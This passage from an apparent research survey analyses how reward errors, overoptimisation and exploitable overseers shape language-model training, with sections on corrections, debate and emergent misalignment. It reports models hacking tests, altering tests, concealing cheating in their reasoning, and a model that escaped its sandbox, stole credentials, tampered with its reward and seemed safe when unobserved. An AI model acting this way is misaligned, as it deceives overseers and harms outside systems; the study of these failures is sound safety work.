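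Their training also used a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Developers add such penalties for stability, but with a weak reward signal the penalty can cause a loss of accuracy that no amount of training removes. If the overseer's rewards are not normalised, the best policy under the penalty multiplies its starting odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the policy starts at 60% right and β is 0.25, it settles at 98.8% with true rewards, 97.8% with the example overseer's J of 0.85, and 77% with a J of 0.2. GRPO's normalisation changes the exact figures, but according to Gupta and Joshi, the analysis by Rad and colleagues also finds that the end point depends on J when there is a KL penalty. The "rate, not fate" prediction therefore holds only when there is no KL penalty.

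Even without a penalty, the effect of random errors depends on more than J. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, as Gupta and Joshi summarise them, a policy trained with correct rewards scored 20.8. With a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

The standard deviation in the formula may explain the experimental result. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are right. An overseer with 10% false positives and 60% false negatives produces a gap of 0.89 between the normalised scores of right and wrong answers. If we swap the two error rates, J stays the same but the gap falls to 0.62, because rewards for wrong answers now account for most of the variation in scores. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, the gap is larger with the overseer that has more false positives. So the experimental result may apply mainly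 to hard tasks, where most answers are wrong.

Lv and colleagues also tried overseers that made their own mistakes. They trained three *reward models*, which learn to predict people's ratings, to be 65%, 75% and 85% accurate, and used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests for help. GPT-4o then judged the trained Qwen models head to head. The Qwen model trained with the 85% accurate reward model won only 4 percentage points more often than it lost against the one trained with the 75% accurate reward model. It led the one trained with the 65% accurate reward model by about 25 points.

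The researchers suggest two reasons for the sharp drop. The weakest reward model makes more than twice as many mistakes as the best one, and its scores cluster around the middle of the scale, so even its correct verdicts give little information about which answer is better. The researchers couldn't separate the two effects. They also didn't establish that the mistakes were random, so the experiment is more a test of whether policies can learn well from imperfect reward models than of the theory of random errors.

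### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows an overseer's error rates can undo their average effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their *backward correction* solves the earlier formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) ÷ J.

In the example, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of about 1.12 and a rejected one gets about −0.06. A right answer, which the overseer accepts 90% of the time, then earns an average of exactly 1, and a wrong answer averages exactly 0.

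Individual rewards are still unreliable, and the correction magnifies their fluctuations. Dividing by a J of 0.1 makes them ten times as large. The developer also needs both error rates, and overestimating them shrinks J, which magnifies the fluctuations further.

The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It gives each accepted answer a weight equal to that rate and each rejected answer that rate minus 1, which are 0.10 and −0.90 in the example. The weight for a right answer averages zero, because 90% of 0.10 offsets 10% of −0.90. The weight for a wrong answer averages −0.85. On average, training therefore makes wrong answers less likely and has no direct effect on right ones. This has the same effect as rewarding right answers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The forward correction avoids the magnified fluctuations because it doesn't divide by J.

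GRPO's normalisation would cancel the backward correction if the developer applied the correction first. The correction shifts and stretches all the rewards by the same amounts, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation reverses that. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalisation. Even then, the correction doesn't change which answers training favours on average, because the uncorrected rewards already push in the right direction if J is above 0, only less strongly. A large part of the benefit should come from restoring the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty.

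To estimate the false-negative rate during training, the researchers used a small language model to recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 500 answers and rejects 500, and the language model accepts 5 of 50 sampled rejections. That suggests that about 50 of the 500 rejections are wrong, so the checker rejects about 50 of 550 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 9%. The estimate assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that the language model's judgements are correct.

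With these estimates, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six maths tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models, compared with training on the checker's rewards alone. Training directly on the small model's verdicts as rewards gave worse results than training on the checker's.

Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question and answer. Cai and colleagues tested them with an overseer that broke this assumption. It rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. J was 0.75 for the first group of formats and 0.35 for the second, so an equation for random errors would predict learning in both. Without a correction, though, training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the backward and forward corrections, the score rose to 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrections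 helped even though their assumption was false, but the uncorrected result suggests that J is unreliable when errors depend on the answer.

The corrections don't always work under such a violation. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhu and Kang (2026), who replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong answers that the model tended to give. The forward correction failed in that experiment even when given the true error rates. According to the survey, nobody has tested either correction against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

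### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve even when its overseer hands out rewards at random, although J is then 0 and the policy should learn nothing. Shao and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi discuss, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random and saw its accuracy on MATH-500 rise by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems, and models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

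Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. Shao and colleagues blame clipping, which they think leaves a net push towards habits the model already has, in this case reasoning by writing code. Chen and colleagues (2026) reply that this push is too small to explain the gains. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, and report gains outside the Qwen family.

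*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report its finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination can't be the whole explanation. It finds that models can improve even with meaningless rewards on tasks they were already good at. For example, both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B improved on some logic puzzles when trained with random rewards. These rewards gave no meaningful improvement on tasks the models weren't already good at, such as maths for Llama and harder logic puzzles for both. A bad reward may sometimes be enough when training only has to bring out an ability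 the model already has.

This dispute weakens the evidence that policies tolerate random errors. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using 40 words and phrases common in reasoning, such as "wait" and "therefore", without ever checking its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, before it began to reason at such length that it ran out of space to answer. Rewarding correct answers produced a peak less than 6 points higher, and the policy trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the problems kept about a third of that gain. Most of that policy's rise from 5% to 72% therefore didn't depend on the overseer telling right answers from wrong ones.

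Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers compare faulty rewards with random ones and with rewards for format alone, use more than one model family, and test on problems written after the model's training cutoff. Only a few of the experiments on random errors so far come close to meeting these recommendations. Gupta and Joshi also think contamination casts doubt on every MATH-500 result for Qwen2.5-Math.

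## Systematic errors that a trained system can learn to exploit

Random errors weaken the training signal, but it still favours good outputs. A systematic false positive can instead train the system towards a different behaviour, because any output that triggers the error earns full reward, whether or not the output is good.

Suppose a policy is working on questions that are too hard for it and gives 1,000 answers, all wrong. Ten of them happen to contain a phrase that makes the overseer accept them, so the overseer's false-positive rate is 1%. If developers train the policy with GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question against each other, the phrase can spread as follows:

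1. With eight answers per question, about 8% of the groups contain the phrase at least once. In the other groups every answer scores 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.
2. In a group where one answer contains the phrase, only that answer scores above average. Training makes the phrase more likely, along with whatever else usually comes with it.
3. Once the phrase appears in 10% of answers, 57% of the groups contain it, and training reinforces it far more often than before.
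4. By the time it appears in 90% of answers, the overseer is accepting 90% of wrong answers. Its false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 90%, although the overseer itself hasn't changed.

On easier questions, right answers earn the same reward as the phrase, so training can reinforce either. But because the right answer usually changes from one question to the next and the phrase earns the reward on all of them, the phrase has the advantage on questions the policy often gets wrong.

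### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem into mathematical form. Their policy moves between situations, or states, and each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1. The policy sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function C may have altered:

observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s).

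"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" distinguishes the true reward from the reward a system observes. In most states the two are equal. One of the paper's examples is a boat-racing game in which a policy learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In the lagoon, the observed reward was high and the true reward was 0. More experience doesn't correct an error like this, because the policy receives the same false reward every time it returns.

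If the corruption function C can be anything, no policy can do well in every world. Every world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. A policy therefore behaves the same way in both. Over T steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to T, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't fix this. An environment might have 1,000 states, of which only two have a false observed reward. One has a true reward of 0.001 and an observed reward of 1, and the other has the reverse. A policy that maximises observed reward will settle in the first state and get 0.999 less true reward at every step than a policy that maximises true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy which allows for corruption and tries to infer the true rewards can do just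 as badly, because its observations don't distinguish corrupt states from the others.

Christiano's bound does not apply here because it assumes that failures are equally likely on every action. Only 0.2% of the states are corrupt, but their rewards are almost completely wrong, and the policy goes directly to one of them.

The paper describes two solutions. The first is to let the policy learn about a state while it is in other states, as when a household robot asks a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really so valuable. If the policy's observations are corrupted in at most q states, it can find a state's true reward by majority vote after observing that state from more than 2q different states. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow this, because the policy learns a state's reward only while it is in that state.

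The second is *quantilisation*, which means picking at random from all the states with a high observed reward instead of taking the highest. If high-reward states are plentiful and the policy can stay wherever it likes, its average loss per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(share of states that are corrupt))².

With two corrupt states in 1,000, the loss is at most 0.09 instead of 0.999. Because the policy doesn't seek the highest reward, it gets slightly less reward but will probably avoid the corrupt states. This works only if good states far outnumber corrupt ones, which may not be true of hard tasks.

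### Overoptimisation

Reward models are wrong by varying amounts across all outputs rather than completely wrong about a few. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true rewards. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

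At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Then it levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, two formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Best-of-n means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

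With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, so the extra searching makes the result worse even though the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues arrived at the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve to data they already had.

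Their analysis also separates random errors from systematic ones. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, some of the optimisation would go into selecting lucky noise. With normally distributed scores, the share of the proxy's gain that is real would be

variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of noise).

When the two variances are equal, half the gain in the proxy score is real. The true score would therefore still rise whenever the proxy score did, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that are unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy can learn to reward length, and the policy can then learn to write answers far longer than anyone wants.

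Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. The two policies compared, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, overoptimised by about the same amount. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy. If developers replaced the proxy with a freshly trained one k times during training, and the formula held in each round, the final gold score would rise by βd log k.

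*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a law that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their measurements. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. All these experiments use a model as the standard of truth, so they leave out the mistakes people make when they judge.

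### Delay, plateau and collapse

Gao and colleagues had to take the proxies' errors as they came. Egashira and colleagues instead chose the errors themselves, adding one pattern at a time to an otherwise perfect overseer. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They tuned the difficulty so that the models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect overseer. Accuracy on 500 new problems was as follows:

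| What the overseer got wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
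| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In most cases, random errors and systematic false negatives slowed learning but led to a similar end point, though OLMo finished well short when the overseer rejected half its right answers. Qwen learned to do the sums even when the overseer rejected every answer in English, after first switching to Chinese. Under the same rule, OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that misled the program detecting the language.

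Systematic false positives did more damage. When the overseer accepted near misses, accuracy improved and then reached a *plateau*. By about step 50, the overseer was accepting almost every answer, and the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the reward.

"Certainly" also led to a plateau and "python" to a collapse, although the two errors look similar. Training reinforced the whole way of answering that came with each word, not just the word itself. With "Certainly", the policies opened with the word and then did the sum normally. With "python", they wrote something resembling a program, followed by an invented result, a way of answering that was useless.

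Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. An answer's advantage is its reward after GRPO's normalisation. The conditional advantage is the average over all answers that contain the trigger, using true rewards:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the outputs y that contain t.

If 20% of answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.4, so a right answer has an advantage of 2 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. The conditional advantage is 0.5 for a phrase whose answers are right 40% of the time and about −0.38 for one whose answers are right 5% of the time.

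To see how much this matters, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with an overseer that accepted anything containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase the overseer rewarded | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
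| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarding phrases that tend to come with right answers led to a plateau even when the phrases were rare, because they spread along with the right answers. Rewarding phrases that tend to come with wrong answers led to a collapse if the phrases were common. For example, the policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over. The phrase "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but did no lasting harm. It was rare and seldom appeared in the good answers the policy was learning, so it faded before the policy could learn to use it.

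One phrase ruined the policy and another had no effect, although both triggered the same kind of error and had similar conditional advantages. A developer could in principle calculate both numbers before training, but only for triggers the developer already knows about and with true judgements of a sample of outputs.

The overseer's initial error rate predicts much less. Collapse can follow even when the false-positive rate starts very low and Youden's J is therefore close to 1. Egashira and colleagues modified the overseer that accepted near misses on either side of the right value so that it accepted them on only one side. It now accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but both models did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because the two-sided error is centred on the right value, so aiming for that value is still the safest way to earn the reward. But if the right value is 100 and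 the overseer accepts anything from 100 to 110, a policy that can't hit a number exactly does better to aim for 105.

The effect of a trigger also depends on how often it works. When "python" fooled the overseer only half the time, the policies didn't exploit it, and training was almost as good as with a perfect overseer. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen started to collapse, then began to recover after about step 100. A simple calculation fits these results. If answers written as code are always wrong, they are rewarded only as often as the trigger works. Answers worked out normally are rewarded as often as they are right, which is about 20% of the time at first and can reach 90%. A trigger that works half the time therefore stops being worthwhile once the policy can solve half the sums, but one that always works is still rewarded more often than normal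 answers that are right 90% of the time.

The same error can also affect some policies much more than others. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which only held back the other two models, made it collapse at most of the tolerances the researchers tried. They think this is because it could already get close to the right value, so rewarding near misses did not push it to improve.

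### How often a correct overseer has to step in

Developers can sometimes use a reliable overseer for a small part of training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating the faulty overseer with a perfect one. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect overseer at one step in ten was enough for training to get past the plateau, though with a delay. With the "python" error, training still collapsed at that rate, only a little more slowly. The perfect overseer had to judge every second step to prevent the collapse.

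In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but attached it to correct work. The faulty overseer then accepted everything, so its judgements gave no training signal and the policies learned almost entirely from the perfect overseer. The faulty overseer's false-positive rate still rose to nearly 100%, but this did little harm because the policies by then gave few wrong answers.

The results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But they come from one arithmetic task and from errors the researchers wrote themselves. Real overseers have several weaknesses at once, and no one gives the policy a trigger it is sure to find.

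### Overseers that developers actually use

Gupta and Joshi collect the evidence on overseers whose errors nobody introduced on purpose, and AI judges perform poorly in it. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a judge that could be swayed by text with no real content, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock words. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) saw training on maths problems collapse in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, so whether a policy finds a weakness can be partly luck. Retraining the judge on the weaknesses they had found prevented the collapses, but a new search found other inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

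Huang and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges were more accurate than rule-based checkers on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. With one fine-tuned judge, the reward diverged from true performance at around step 450. A judge that classified answers directly, without writing out its reasoning, resisted exploitation. Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a model that scores individual reasoning steps, then rephrased the policy's answers. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what the policy had learned was a style that the scoring model rewarded.

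Other studies looked at judges that mark answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that a weak medical judge newly credited, the share that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet judges that worked without the list still preferred the untrained model on 78% of questions, so the list itself was rewarding the wrong things. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

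Unit tests have given more mixed results. Zhang (2026) trained a policy on programming tasks whose tests passed some wrong programs. These errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20 points, and false positives didn't increase over 800 steps. This is probably because each set of tests had different gaps, so the policy couldn't learn a general way to exploit them.

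A policy that can alter the tests does have a general trick for passing them, as Khalifa and colleagues found with their arithmetic puzzle. Wu and Tang (2026) saw the same thing with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which ended up cheating on 99.9% of its attempts at programming problems and solving 1.2%. Policies in this setting sometimes tried to cheat, failed, and went back to real solutions before later succeeding at cheating, so a developer who checked while they were producing real solutions would have seen nothing wrong.

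Wrong answer keys are systematic errors that a policy can't carry over to other questions. Zhu and Kang measured their effect on accuracy by replacing reference answers with a model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Accuracy declined steadily as the number of errors grew, without collapsing. But when given several attempts at each problem, the trained models solved fewer problems than they had before training.

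About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the fully replaced key were correct. They had been counted as wrong because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise them. This makes the small loss somewhat less surprising. According to Gupta and Joshi, checking the answers again was the only remedy that worked.

People make exploitable errors too. Gao and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball, because the people watching rewarded what they saw. A gold reward model can't reveal errors of this kind, because it contains no information about what the people giving feedback would have wanted if they had seen more. AI judges used as the standard of truth have the same problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against judges that reason before they answer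 also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used to check the results.

### What a policy learns from getting away with it

In the examples so far, the harm is confined to the task, where the policy cheats or gives useless answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that it can spread much further. They trained language models on coding tasks whose tests could be passed without solving the problem. The models learned about the tricks either from their instructions or from *synthetic documents*, which are invented articles and blog posts added to their earlier training data. Models that learned to cheat then behaved badly in unrelated tests. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning harmful behaviour that the training did not directly reward.

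Anthropic's models and training environments aren't public, so the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. In one version, the instructions described three ways to beat the tests and told the models not to use them. All four still learned to use them in most runs. In the other, the models' only information about these methods came from about 70,000 synthetic documents. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, but the GPT-OSS models didn't.

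In the runs that used synthetic documents, the Olmo models that cheated also misbehaved more broadly, giving misaligned responses between 5.7% and 12.8% of the time overall. Most of these responses came from a single test, in which a model could frame a colleague. One model framed the colleague 65% of the time, while its rates of misaligned responses on the other reported tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%.

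To find out how much of this came from cheating, Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but with the tricks disabled. Olmo-32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. For Olmo-7B, the most misaligned of the runs with synthetic documents, the difference was less certain because the comparison model had also become more misaligned. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic hadn't found. So the effect seems to be real in some models, but its size varies a lot, and some of it comes from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

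They also found an effect of adding a KL penalty that the original study hadn't reported. Models trained with the penalty tended to cheat while claiming in their written reasoning to be solving the problem. Without it, models were more likely to mention the trick in their reasoning, and they showed more misalignment elsewhere. A developer who relies on a model's written reasoning to catch cheating could therefore make the cheating harder to see by adding this common safeguard.

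Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, then trained a much larger model, the size of Claude Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to approximate what a normal training run might produce if Anthropic hadn't worked to prevent cheating.

The resulting model, named Hacker-Opus, did far more than cheat on its tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after describing the systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward that advice. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

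Some of the simulations copied real incidents, including one that Hugging Face and OpenAI had reported. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating during training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in the models involved in the real incidents.

Hacker-Opus was also hard to catch because it seemed well behaved when a test had no obvious grader, or no way to earn reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to protect itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. Its behaviour fits a policy that has learned to do whatever a grader will reward, which is roughly what it was trained to do. In an assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment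 this severe. It has added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules.

The most direct remedy is to find and fix the hackable environments, but Anthropic says that reducing cheating gets harder as models advance. Another approach, *inoculation prompting*, changes the instructions instead of the rewards. During training, developers tell the model to do what they don't want, such as beating the tests by any means, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. The idea is that a model rewarded for cheating when asked to cheat has less reason to learn to break rules in general. Qi and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a backstop for cheating that other measures miss.

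Inoculation doesn't stop the model from learning to cheat, and it may only make the cheating depend on the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when certain cues are in the context. If something in ordinary use resembles the training instruction, the behaviour could return. Testing the model without the instruction wouldn't reveal this, just as Hacker-Opus looked safe when tested without a grader.

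## Why the error rate depends on which questions reach the overseer

An error rate is an average over a mix of questions and outputs, so it can change when the mix does. A doctor might misread 1% of ordinary chest X-rays but 50% of those that show a certain rare disease. If a hospital starts sending her mostly patients with that disease, her error rate will rise towards 50%, even though she reads each kind of X-ray as well as before.

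The *natural distribution* is the mix of questions an overseer would normally see, and developers usually measure its errors on this mix. The *induced distribution* is the mix that reaches the overseer once the trained systems have adapted to its judgements. An overseer that accepts anything containing the word "python" can have a very low error rate on the natural distribution and still be wrong almost every time on the induced distribution.

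### How far the error rate can rise

If no question becomes more than k times as common, the overseer's error rate can't grow more than k-fold. The error rate is the sum, over all possible questions, of each question's share of the mix times the chance that the overseer gets it wrong, so it can't grow by a larger factor than the shares do. For example, an overseer that errs on 1% of questions will err on at most 5% if none becomes more than five times as common. A developer can use this bound without knowing which questions the overseer gets wrong.

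The same reasoning applies to outputs. In best-of-n, an output can win only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of being drawn in a single sample. The error rate can therefore grow at most n-fold.

Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs fall in the overseer's *blind spot*, meaning they are bad but the overseer scores them above all other outputs. The overseer picks one of these outputs whenever a sample contains any.

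| Outputs sampled | Chance that the overseer picks a blind-spot output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 64 | 47% | 64% |
| 300 | 95% | 100% |

The bound is too high in the later rows because large samples often contain several blind-spot outputs, and the overseer can pick only one of them.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction p of outputs. This makes each of those outputs 1/p times as likely as before and rules out the rest, so the error rate grows at most 1/p-fold. With p at 10%, the blind spot accounts for at most 10% of the choices, however highly the overseer scores it. Best-of-10 gives nearly the same protection. Both methods limit errors by selecting less strongly, so they also lose some of the improvement that a good overseer could have produced.

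Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a policy that learns to exploit an error can make a rare output thousands of times as common. Adding a KL penalty of strength β, with rewards between 0 and 1, means that the ideal policy makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. With a β of 0.25 that is about 55 times, so the bound guarantees only that an initial 1% error rate will stay below 55%.

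### What resampling can reach

A developer can also draw answers until one scores above a chosen threshold, which is called *rejection sampling*. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how accurate the result can be. Raising the threshold lowers the overseer's false-positive rate, F, but also the share of right answers that it accepts, T. The *ROC curve* plots T against F for every possible threshold. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability π, an accepted answer is right with probability

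Tπ ÷ (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

When the overseer that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones judges answers to a question that the policy gets right 10% of the time, two-thirds of the answers it accepts will be right. The policy needs about 7.4 attempts on average to get an answer accepted.

Whether a stricter threshold would help depends on the ratio of T to F as both approach zero, which is the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point. In the limit, selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by this slope. If the slope is 18, the same as the ratio of 90% to 5%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:1, and more samples can't raise accuracy above two-thirds. Reaching 99% would take a slope of 891. Accuracy can reach 100% if some right answers score higher than every wrong one, but it falls to zero if the top-scoring answers are all wrong, as with the blind spot.

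Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. Dorner and colleagues also show that when answers are simply right or wrong, its accuracy can fall with more samples (overoptimisation) only if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be right over some range of scores.

A developer can't find the limit by trying a few samples and extending the trend. Suppose two overseers differ only in how they score one wrong answer, which makes up one in 10,000 outputs and which only one of them scores above everything else. With 10 samples, that answer turns up about 0.1% of the time, so the overseers look equally good. With 100,000 samples, it almost always turns up, and the overseer that scores it highest picks it. Dorner and colleagues prove that when accuracy levels off below 100%, the results up to any fixed number of samples are compatible, to within any margin, with an eventual accuracy of either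 0% or 100%. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as overseers with few samples, but a gap opened as the number grew.

Dorner and colleagues also connect this limit to training. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy under reinforcement learning approaches the results of rejection sampling. The limit applies to errors that recur, because they give each output a fixed score. A wrong answer that passes once will always pass, so it gets the same reward as a right one and training does not favour either. The limit does not apply to random errors by an overseer that judges afresh each time, so it is consistent with the prediction that a policy can eliminate its failures under such errors as long as Youden's J is above 0.

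When samples are few and false positives rare, the limit hardly matters. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers an overseer that accepts or rejects each of n answers, after which the developer submits one of the accepted answers at random. For a fixed false-negative rate, false positives lower the chance of submitting a correct answer by at most n times the false-positive rate. If the policy is correct 10% of the time and the overseer accepts 90% of correct answers, ten samples give a 61% chance of success without false positives. A false-positive rate of 0.1% can lower that by at most 1 percentage point. With 1,000 samples, the bound is 100 percentage points and therefore useless, and the chance of success approaches its ceiling of 99%.

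### When the debaters choose the questions

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the trained systems also influence which questions the overseer has to answer. Two models argue about whether an answer is right, and a judge, usually a person, decides which model wins. Papers on debate often call the model that defends the answer Alice and the one that challenges it Bob.

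*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces through the function to defend it, and Bob replies that a library it uses behaves differently from what she says. She cites the library's documentation, and he answers that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the company runs.

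This saves the judge from reading the whole program, but the judge then sees only the questions that the debaters have narrowed the dispute to. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions on software, a debater trained with a reward for winning has a reason to steer the dispute towards that 1%.

The main mathematical results on debate mostly do not address this problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that a judge can settle a very long argument by checking a fixed number of its steps, as long as people could verify the whole argument given enough time. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

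Their model allows for random disagreement among judges. In one example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning. She leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, human raters are asked about the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. Asking many raters averages out their differences. But if most people misjudge the study in the same way, their mistake counts as the correct answer under the protocol.

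Even with random variation, small shifts can add up over a long argument. The proof therefore assumes that shifting the probabilities behind all the judgements by at most 1 percentage point shifts the probability of the final conclusion by less than K points. The number of judgements needed grows with K² but, for a fixed K, not with the length of the argument. The constants in the published protocol put that number in the millions even when K is 1, though they come from a proof and aren't an estimate of what a real debate would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge wrongly answers some subset of questions.

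Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, deals with a different weakness, *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding its factors would take too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but neither debater knows which, so Bob can only guess which one the judge should check.

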